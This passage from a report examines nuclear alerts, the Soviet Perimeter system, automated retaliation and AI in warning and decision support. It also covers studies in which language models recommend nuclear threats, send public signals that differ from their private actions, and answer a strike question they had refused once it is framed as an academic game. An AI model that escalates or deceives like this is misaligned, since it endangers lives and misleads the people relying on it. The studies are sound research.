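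Restraint was easier for Pakistan because the single missile did not explode and the two countries were not in a crisis. A missile arriving during the week of their February 2019 air battle would have looked more like an attack. Both countries are also believed to store most of their nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, so Pakistan had little reason to fear a nuclear first strike within minutes.

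### Whether alerts deter

Officials who ordered alerts usually meant to prevent a war. A US military memo written after the 1958 Lebanon and Taiwan crises, and published by the National Security Archive, called the readiness of US forces "a clear warning" to the communist countries and "a powerful deterrent". Alerts can also make a first strike less attractive by protecting forces, whether or not the other side sees them as a warning. But calling alerts too often exhausts the troops, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

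Leaders have often used nuclear alerts, but none has led to a nuclear war. Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, found that nuclear powers threatened or considered nuclear use far more often than many scholars had believed. He did not try to judge whether the threats and alerts had achieved anything.

In several cases the alerts probably achieved little. In October 1969, Nixon secretly put nuclear forces on higher alert and had armed bombers fly 18-hour missions over northern Alaska, less than two years after the crash at Thule. Sagan and Suri explain in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that he wanted to show Moscow and Hanoi he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. Burr and Kimball write that the Soviet government gave him no help with Vietnam and may have thought the alert pointless, since the two countries were not in a crisis.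 If Brezhnev was bluffing in 1973, the alert that year had no Soviet intervention to prevent.

The Cuban missile crisis is a stronger example for supporters of alerts. Burr and Kimball think fear of an accident or miscalculation pushed both Kennedy and Khrushchev towards a settlement. Schelling thought a threat could work this way even if nobody would carry it out deliberately, because a crisis might get out of control. But such a threat works only if the danger is real, so a government cannot make its alerts perfectly safe and still rely on fear of an accident to persuade its rival.

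The absence of war after so many alerts is also hard to interpret. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, borrows Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls", since a near miss can be evidence either that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed. Most of the alerts described here were also largely one-sided. The Soviet Union did not match the American alert of 1973, and the United States did not match the Soviet alert of 1983 or the Russian one of 2022. Both sides raised their nuclear alert during a direct confrontation only in 1962, when neither had large numbers of missiles ready to launch within minutes or satellites that could detect a launch.

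## Retaliation by machine or by orders given in advance

A country could have hundreds of nuclear weapons left after a first strike and still fail to retaliate if a decapitation strike, an attack on the leadership, had killed everyone with the authority to order it. A government can guard against this by launching on warning, while its leaders are still alive to give the order. It can also arrange for retaliation without them, by giving authority to people likely to survive or by automating part of the process.

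### How Perimeter works

The best-known arrangement of this kind is Soviet. According to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, "Dead Hand" is a nickname for the whole Soviet approach to retaliating after the loss of the leadership, and "Perimeter" is one of several communication systems that support it. Western writers use the two names interchangeably. The Soviet government ordered Perimeter's development in 1974 and put it on duty in January 1985, according to *Что такое система «Мертвая рука»*, a guide by the Russian news outlet RBC. In a 1984 test, a rocket launched near Polotsk in Belarus radioed an order to a missile at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, which took off and hit a test range in Kamchatka.

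Podvig and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The leadership activates the system. In Podvig's account it does so with the preliminary command, which it would normally send only after detecting a missile attack. Former Soviet officers have said that leaders would activate it earlier, in a crisis.
2. Sensors measure light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
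3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If the link is dead and no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passes to duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers can then launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over the country and broadcast the launch order. Any silo missiles that survived the attack launch automatically, without their crews doing anything. Later versions can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

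For the silo missiles, the officers in the bunker are the last people who can prevent a launch.

### What is documented and what is rumour

The rockets are the best-documented part of the system. American intelligence noticed the 1984 test, and the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. Evidence for the role of the bunker officers comes mainly from retired insiders. In *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, the exiled Russian politician Khodorkovsky (2026) names Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Soviet nuclear command and control, as the source for Bruce Blair's first public description of the system. Yarynich later made clear that people in the bunker had the final say. Some other insiders told interviewers that the Soviet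 Union never put a dead hand system into service, although Horowitz and colleagues think they may have meant a fully automatic one.

The popular picture of a computer that would fire the whole arsenal by itself has much weaker support. Soviet planners did consider something close to it. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes a design in which the command rockets, once activated, would have launched unless someone stopped them within a set time. The planners dropped this design because they feared nobody would be able to stop it. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence-industry department, complained in a memo that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Under that proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic when war seemed imminent and told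 the adversary they had done so. The memo is good evidence that no automatic mode was operating then, since Belyakov is unlikely to have lobbied for something the armed forces already used.

It is less clear whether Russia has an automatic mode now. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on Perimeter and its recent upgrade, has written that it can retaliate in either an "automated" mode, in which a person makes the final decision, or an "automatic" one, which needs no further human decision once the leadership has switched it on. Podvig thinks automatic retaliation was already possible in the 1980s, though in 2006 he wrote that Perimeter had no automatic response. The two statements are consistent if Soviet engineers built the means for an automatic launch and commanders never used them. Khalin is well placed to know what the equipment can do, but no public evidence shows which mode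 Russia uses.

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on Russian procurement records to report in September 2026 that Russia had brought the system back. It was part of an investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center. Between 2018 and 2024, the armed forces bought enough steel for three Eiffel towers and more than 600 kilometres of cable for a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Podvig accepts that a large upgrade took place but rejects the word "reactivated" because nobody had switched the system off. Construction at the site began in 1982, and the bunker is one of several reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft.

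The records support Podvig's reading better than they support the headline. They show building work, but not that the system had stopped working before that work began. Something new probably entered service, since a Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the bunker had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials.

### Authority and orders given in advance

The United States dealt with the same fear through pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved the policy in 1957, and detailed instructions to senior commanders followed in 1959. The commanders could use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if there was no time to get a decision from the president or no way to reach him. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement. The instructions Johnson inherited called for a full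 nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country was responsible. In 1968 he changed the instructions to allow a smaller response and to treat the two countries separately.

A commander can consider things that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But pre-delegation increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war, and it gives them that power when they know least. A general who could not reach Washington during a crisis might not know whether the president was dead or the telephone line had failed.

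On taking office, each British prime minister handwrites letters containing orders for the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. The commanders may open them only if they conclude that the British government no longer exists. The prime minister can reportedly instruct each commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or place the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

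The letters leave the decision to an elected leader, who makes it calmly and in private but without knowing anything about the attack. Because their contents are secret, an enemy must allow for retaliation even if the prime minister has forbidden it. The arrangement especially suits submarines because a hidden crew can spend days checking whether Britain still has a government, reportedly in part by listening for BBC radio. Officers in a bunker that may already be a target cannot count on having that long.

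### Whether these arrangements reduce the pressure to launch

A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow an attack has less reason to launch on a warning alone. Former Soviet officers have said that Perimeter was meant to give Soviet leaders this assurance. With the system activated, a leader who received an ambiguous warning could wait to see whether anything exploded. None of the false warnings of 1979, 1980 or 1983 would have met Perimeter's conditions, because no warhead arrived. This purpose also explains why the Soviet government kept the system secret, which prevented it from deterring an enemy but not from reassuring the leaders who knew about it.

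Podvig similarly writes that the Soviet Union planned from the early 1970s mainly to ride out an attack, and that a command system able to survive one is normal and even essential. But Perimeter cannot protect silo missiles, so a government that wants to use them still has a reason to launch early. Russia has kept both Perimeter and the option of launching on warning.

However, a dead hand adds a way for nuclear war to start by mistake. Perimeter requires several things to go wrong together, but as with two warning sensors, this protects only against unrelated faults. A single explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could both set off the sensors and cut the link to the leadership, and the sensors could not show who was responsible. Leaders who had survived but lost contact might also be trying to end the war while the officers in the bunker were preparing to retaliate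 on their behalf.

How much protection those officers provide depends on what they know. Podvig asks whether it matters if an operator sees a red light and turns the key, or if the signal turns the key directly. He worries more about automating the earlier steps, in which officers assess the warning and leaders send the preliminary command. His argument is persuasive if the operator has only the light to go on. But nearly all the Soviet officers who received the mistaken alert order of the 1970s ignored it, whereas an automatic relay would have passed it on.

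### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should build its own system, based on artificial intelligence, to detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had made beforehand. They thought hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond, so an attack might cripple American nuclear command and control before anyone could order retaliation.

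*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reviews the debate and notes that few scholars support automating nuclear use. Critics point out that computers malfunction and that hackers might trigger a launch or block one. A system that learned from data would have no real nuclear wars to learn from, and its users might not understand how it reached its conclusions. It could also act before anyone had time to notice a mistake.

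These objections are more serious for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal than for Perimeter. Perimeter gains time by waiting for nuclear explosions. Their system is meant to respond faster than a president could, so it would have to act on sensor evidence, without the people who have caught every false warning so far. If it waited for explosions, speed would matter much less, because the submarines at sea could retaliate hours later.

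Lowther and McGiffin are right that surviving submarines are no use if nobody can send them an order, but there are other ways to solve that problem. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) recommends strengthening the ability to retaliate after a first strike, which could include better-protected communications. The United States has long automated the transmission of orders while leaving the decision to people. From 1968 the Strategic Air Command had a network that, once a person had started it, could deliver a launch order even if an attack then destroyed the command centres.

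Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that doubt their second-strike capability to be the most tempted to automate. A government confident that it could retaliate, such as the American one, gains little from automation and takes on the risk of accidents. They add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them, and that a country with weak conventional forces might threaten automatic nuclear escalation to limit an attack. The Soviet Union is almost the only test case. It had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, so its fear was of losing its leadership. A large arsenal alone may therefore not remove the temptation to automate.

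### Automated threats as a tool of coercion

A government might also automate its nuclear forces to get its way in a crisis. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare such a crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver knows that only one of them can still swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the launch decision to a computer could have the same effect. A computer does not take the cost of a nuclear war into account before launching unless it is programmed to.

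They predicted that people facing an automated threat would think nuclear use more likely and be more willing to back down. They also expected automation to have drawbacks for the country making the threat, because its targets would feel more threatened, want to spend more on defence and be less willing to give up their own nuclear weapons. Finally, they predicted greater fear of an accidental launch.

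They tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. Putin keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other artificial intelligence will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real and, in the automated version, that the system is switched on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether Britain should join an intervention anyway.

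| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervened | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for intervening | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

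*Effect of the automated threat compared with the human-controlled one, from Schwartz and Horowitz.*

In the 2023 survey, 20 percent of people strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was under human control. But between 42 and 47 percent supported intervening in each version. Automation did not significantly change how threatened people felt or their views on military spending and disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is partly because any nuclear threat already pushed those answers close to their limits.

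The 2023 wording stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in 2024, along with its counterpart in the human-controlled version, because a real system might let someone override it. People still thought nuclear use was more likely under automation, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

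The MPs' answers followed the opposite pattern. Automation reduced their support for intervening by nine percentage points, equivalent to ten or eleven of the 117, but they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions. This fits poorly with the theory that people back down because automation makes the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that their results are somewhat inconsistent. They offer two plausible explanations, both proposed after the results were known. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the machine, or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

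The figure of 39 percent suggests that the MPs doubted the system would work as announced or that Putin would let it. According to the scenario, the system was on and would fire if NATO intervened, so anyone who fully accepted this should have put the chance near 100 percent. A real government would have even more reason for doubt. Horowitz and colleagues had already pointed out that automation is hard to display because it exists in software, so a leader might give up control without being able to prove it to an adversary. A country is unlikely to share its launch software as proof, and if automated threats work, it has a reason to bluff.

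### What the experiments show about real crises

People were randomly assigned which version to read, or which to read first, so the differences in their answers probably come from the wording of the threat. The experiments are reasonable evidence that automation can change how people judge a threat described in a survey. The MPs' results are less reliable than the public's because the sample was small and each MP saw both versions, which may have made the purpose of the survey easy to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that defends showing each person both versions.

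Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that politicians and the public generally respond to such changes in similar ways. This supports using the public's survey answers in place of politicians' answers, but it doesn't show that either group would act the same way in a war. A prime minister would have intelligence reports, advisers and allies to consult, and would be answerable for abandoning Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz's own experiments also studied only the target of the threat, so they cannot show whether any leader would give up control of nuclear weapons to make such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz think most would not. They describe the effects as modest and advise NATO countries against building such systems.

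### Automated retaliation without nuclear weapons

A machine could also start a conventional war. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) uses the term "automated self-defense" for when a government has in effect delegated the start of an armed conflict to a machine. Its examples are autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles whose encounters escalate, and automatic responses to cyber attacks. Erskine and Miller distinguish this from software that only advises leaders on whether to go to war.

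Much cyber defence is already automatic, and it endangers outsiders when the software strikes back instead of only blocking hostile traffic. The former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden told Wired in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could strike back without human involvement. The agency has not confirmed this. Snowden objected that attackers often route attacks through other people's computers, so an automatic counter-attack might hit a hospital in an uninvolved country. Perimeter is less exposed to this problem, because a nuclear explosion is much harder to fake than the origin of a cyber attack.

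Automatic counter-attacks also raise a legal difficulty. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force but allows self-defence against an armed attack. Before a government responds in a way that amounts to force, it has to judge whether the intrusion was serious enough to be an armed attack, who was behind it and what response would be proportionate. Programmers can set thresholds for these judgements in advance, but investigators may need weeks to establish the facts.

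Erskine and Miller call it "imminent and inevitable" that artificial intelligence will play a more direct part in decisions to use force. Their evidence is mostly indirect. Intelligence agencies already use such systems for analysis, and American technology companies have dropped or worked around their own rules against military work. Advisory software is therefore a safer prediction than automated self-defence, which would require leaders to give up a decision they have usually kept for themselves. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders may give it up more readily if they mistake a language model's fluent answers for reasoned judgement.

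## Artificial intelligence in warning and decision support

Software can influence a nuclear decision without making it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But software could still affect the earlier judgements that leaders depend on about whether a warning is real, what an adversary is preparing and which responses are available.

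Most of the software under discussion uses machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a presentation to the Pugwash disarmament conference, Lin (2025) stresses that AI "is not just one thing". Different functions in nuclear command call for different kinds of AI, and adding AI does not necessarily improve or worsen any of them.

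Fear of these uses is widespread. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* links it to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' decision to move its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. There is less evidence of actual use. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that bringing AI into American nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They cite the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems as an example of work that continues. Theirs is the informed opinion of outsiders rather than an official account.

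### Sorting sensor readings

American early-warning systems are already partly automatic, and machine learning could make them better at recognising what they detect. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

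Such software would have helped with some past false warnings more than others. It might have rejected the 1983 alarm that Stanislav Petrov reported as false, if engineers had included sunlit clouds in its training data. Checking the sensors would not have helped in June 1980, because the fault was in the equipment that passed on their results. In 1995, an accurate program would have identified the Norwegian rocket as a rocket, but that would not have settled whether it was an attack.

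In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warn that military AI is often brittle, meaning it can fail badly on inputs unlike those it learned from. An adversary could also exploit its weaknesses, for example with a decoy that the program mistakes for a missile. A filter that removes more false tracks may also remove some real ones, especially if a new type of missile flies an unfamiliar path.

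### Combining reports

The best official evidence of American plans for combining data is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond. The office wants software that merges satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence into a single picture of space and missile threats. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should give each alert a confidence score, and it should be able to run with analysts approving its results, with people only supervising it, or in "automated workflows".

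The request for proposals shows what the Pentagon wants to buy, but it does not establish that a working system exists or that the software would be used for nuclear warning. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the software as a tool for missile defence, while Agahi cites the plan in an article about nuclear decisions. Agahi's connection is a reasonable inference because, as Chernavskikh and Palayer point out, the United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks.

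Combining reports automatically could expose some errors sooner. In November 1979, officers took up to a minute to compare the displays with the raw sensor data, which software could do in seconds. However, a single combined picture could remove a useful clue, such as the mismatch between the command posts' displays in June 1980. If one program had supplied every post's picture, they would all have seen the same false missiles.

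### Predicting an attack and finding missiles before launch

Software might also give warning before a launch by searching satellite images and other intelligence for signs of preparation, such as launchers leaving their garages. The Defense Innovation Unit's request includes the discovery of "predictive threat behaviors". With a few hours' notice, a government could send submarines to sea or telephone its rival, neither of which it would have time to do after a launch.

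Exercises and precautionary alerts produce many of the same signs as preparations for an attack. If a government raised its alert level because a program predicted an attack, its rival's precautions in response would make the prediction appear correct.

An attacker could use the same search to learn where to aim. Mobile missiles survive because an adversary cannot find them all at once. A World Economic Forum article (2018) warned that a system able to see everything might convince an adversary that its own forces were vulnerable to a disarming first strike. The table shows how good the search would have to be against a country with 40 mobile launchers, assuming the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

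| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |

*Arithmetic with invented numbers.*

An attacker that could destroy nine launchers in ten would still almost certainly face retaliation. The launchers' owner may find this less reassuring, since it would rely on about four launchers and could not know how good its rival's software was. It might disperse its missiles earlier, give commanders more authority or adopt launch on warning. Chernavskikh and Palayer stress that risks grow when either side believes AI has made an attack on such forces more likely to succeed. That belief could be dangerous even if the software worked poorly.

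In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss whether future AI could make the oceans transparent, leaving submarines unable to hide. This would damage crisis stability more than better tracking of land-based missiles would, because all of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, and submarines are the United States' most secure means of retaliation.

### Drafting options

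Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to write and answer questions, could help staff adapt the president's ready-made strike plans or summarise their consequences. They might also make convincing mistakes or omit the option of waiting. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may bias a leader towards acting.

The known military uses in this area are conventional. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon is concentrating its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI to support analysis and planning during the 2026 war with Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites press reports that American forces in that war relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which reportedly brought targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours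 or days.

A strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people on 28 February 2026. Agahi treats it as a warning about relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The military used AI to identify targets in that war, but this does not establish that software selected the school.

Claims that such tools will spread to nuclear planning are predictions. Al-Sibai, in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*, reports that some deterrence experts fear a "slippery slope" in which leaders become so dependent on AI guidance that they would launch if it told them to. The article is journalism about experts' fears, not evidence that any government plans to seek such guidance.

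### Training without real attacks

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that some of the risks come from machine learning itself. One problem is that there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Sensors have recorded thousands of tests, space launches and conventional missiles, so a program can learn what a missile looks like. But it has no real examples of how a nuclear attack differs from a test, or how preparations for an attack differ from a large exercise. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions.

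Engineers can train a warning program on simulated attacks, but adding them to the training data changes what the program's scores mean. Suppose half the training examples are attacks, and the program gives a new event a 90 percent chance of being one. If only one in a hundred of the events it evaluates in real use is an attack, the actual chance is about 8 percent. Engineers could correct the score if they knew how common real attacks are, but that rate is unknown.

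Proving that a program rarely gives false warnings is hard even with plenty of real launches. If staff track 30 launches a day, they will see about 110,000 in ten years. A program limited to one false attack warning a decade could mistake only one of those launches for an attack. To be 95 percent confident that it met this standard, testers would need to see about 330,000 launches, or 30 years' worth, without a false warning. They would still not know how often it would miss a real attack.

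A second problem is that training several programs on the same simulated data could undo the protection that dual phenomenology provides, because the programs could make the same mistake even when their sensors are independent. For example, if every missile that rises from the Norwegian Sea in a simulation is part of an attack, a program that reads infrared data and another that reads radar data could both learn this rule. Both would then have mistaken the research rocket of 1995 for an attack.

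Software that combines the results of two warning programs could make an error worse if it wrongly assumes that the programs err independently. Suppose an attack and a false alarm seem equally likely at first, and each program then puts the chance of an attack at 90 percent. If the programs do err independently, their agreement raises the chance to about 99 percent. If the second has only repeated the first one's mistake, the chance should stay at 90 percent. Training the programs on separate data would help, but separate development teams may still make the same assumptions about how an attack would begin.

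### Whether people catch the errors

All these uses depend on people noticing when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make that less likely. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for both in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

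Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of their wings and tails. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answers. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

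| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

*From Kahn and colleagues; the last row adjusts for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.*

The last row is the best guide to automation bias, because the first two percentages also count trials in which the errors they measure could not occur. Nobody could follow wrong advice when the advice was right. By this measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled. How well the adviser had been tested also mattered more to the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with an extensively tested adviser and 4.6 percent with one still in testing, while the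 public made almost no distinction between the two.

Kahn and colleagues also concluded that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. If so, officers might dismiss a sound warning, but the figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The table has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

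It is also unclear why the cadets showed less automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think their training probably helped, but West Point may attract or select people who are harder to mislead. The cadets were volunteers, about 22 years old, who had not yet served as officers. The experiment did not test whether they would miss a danger because the AI gave no alert.

Identifying ten aircraft in quick succession is also very different from watching for a nuclear attack that may never come. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This may be the more important result for nuclear warning. The officers who rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 knew their computers were unreliable. Their successors might be less sceptical of a system that had been right for ten years.

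### Language models in crisis games

Other researchers have tested what language models recommend in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. In 76 of these, the models had to say how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate, and could recommend no escalation or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

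In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for the model ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Most of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models became more likely to choose them when the scenario added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

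In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models often gave different answers to the same question, and all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The tests used a setting that allows random variation and changed the order of the options each time. A setting that allows less variation would probably produce more agreement, but the advice could still be bad.

Language can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Each model received the same history of nine rounds and chose a level of pressure for the tenth, from doing nothing to a nuclear launch that would win the game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several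 models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but they all took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 full crisis games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 329 turns in total. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

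Payne found that the models would escalate to nuclear weapons, though they rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. No model ever made concessions or withdrew, even under severe pressure, although some reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no time limit, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 percent. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This is relevant to launch on warning, where the deadline creates much of the danger, but the evidence is limited because each model played only 12 games against its rivals.

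The rules of a game can also affect how violent it becomes. Payne included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only escalate a crisis, and occurred only after it had reached the nuclear threshold. This is a fair objection to using the games to estimate how often models would start a nuclear war, but it matters less for results about the actions that models chose themselves.

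This research began in 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple war games. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The later experiments use newer models and more varied tests, but they have not established how a model would behave inside a real command system.

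A model's choice in a game is weak evidence of how a decision-support system would behave. The model plays a national leader, whereas military staff would more likely use one to summarise reports or draft options for people to review. In the game, it risks nothing and may be imitating fiction or trying to win. Its developers could also train it differently for military work. Models also change quickly. Jensen and colleagues' tests, published six months after Payne's, used newer versions of Claude and Gemini.

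The games are better evidence against trusting a model's advice. Staff cannot treat an answer as a settled judgement about the crisis if it changes when they ask again or use another language. Jensen and colleagues say their results do not show that any model is suitable for nuclear decisions.

### More time or less

Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that it could give leaders more time and expose false alarms sooner. In Blair's timeline, warning teams have about three minutes to assess satellite data before officers start calling the president. Software that assessed the data in seconds could nearly double the time available to investigate an apparent submarine attack. In Barrett and colleagues' model, about 40 percent of such alarms were still unresolved at the deadline. With three more minutes, the same formula gives 17 percent unresolved.

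Software could give the president more time to decide by processing warning data faster, but people now use those minutes to check the data. If software replaced that check, the president would have longer to think about a warning that nobody had examined. Leaders would benefit more if software did the routine sorting and officers used the time saved to investigate. A government might instead choose to respond sooner, which could lead its rival to do the same.

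In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could amplify blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. In an earlier chapter, they argued that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide on nuclear use (Slovic and Lin, 2020). More data would not solve that problem if leaders still had only minutes to absorb it.

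A system could also hide uncertainty by reducing conflicting evidence to one confident number. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) recommends decision-support systems that allow for the limits of human cognition. Such systems could, for example, show leaders which sensors disagree and what remains unknown. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for software with transparent reasoning and a record of where its data came from. These features would help officers find errors, but officers would still need enough time to look and permission to tell the president that they did not know.

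## Readiness modes and accidents in automated air and missile defences

Air defence crews often have less time to decide than a president facing a nuclear warning. A sea-skimming missile may appear over a ship's horizon only a minute or so before it hits, so since the 1980s navies and armies have let software handle part of the decision to fire. In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, Scharre counts more than 30 countries with defences that can engage targets on their own under human supervision. These weapons have been in combat for decades, and their operating modes are alert states defined in software.

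### What each setting changes

An American air defence unit works under several settings at once. *FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's manual for air and missile defence, defines all the settings below except the operating mode, which is specific to each weapon.

| Setting | Values | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
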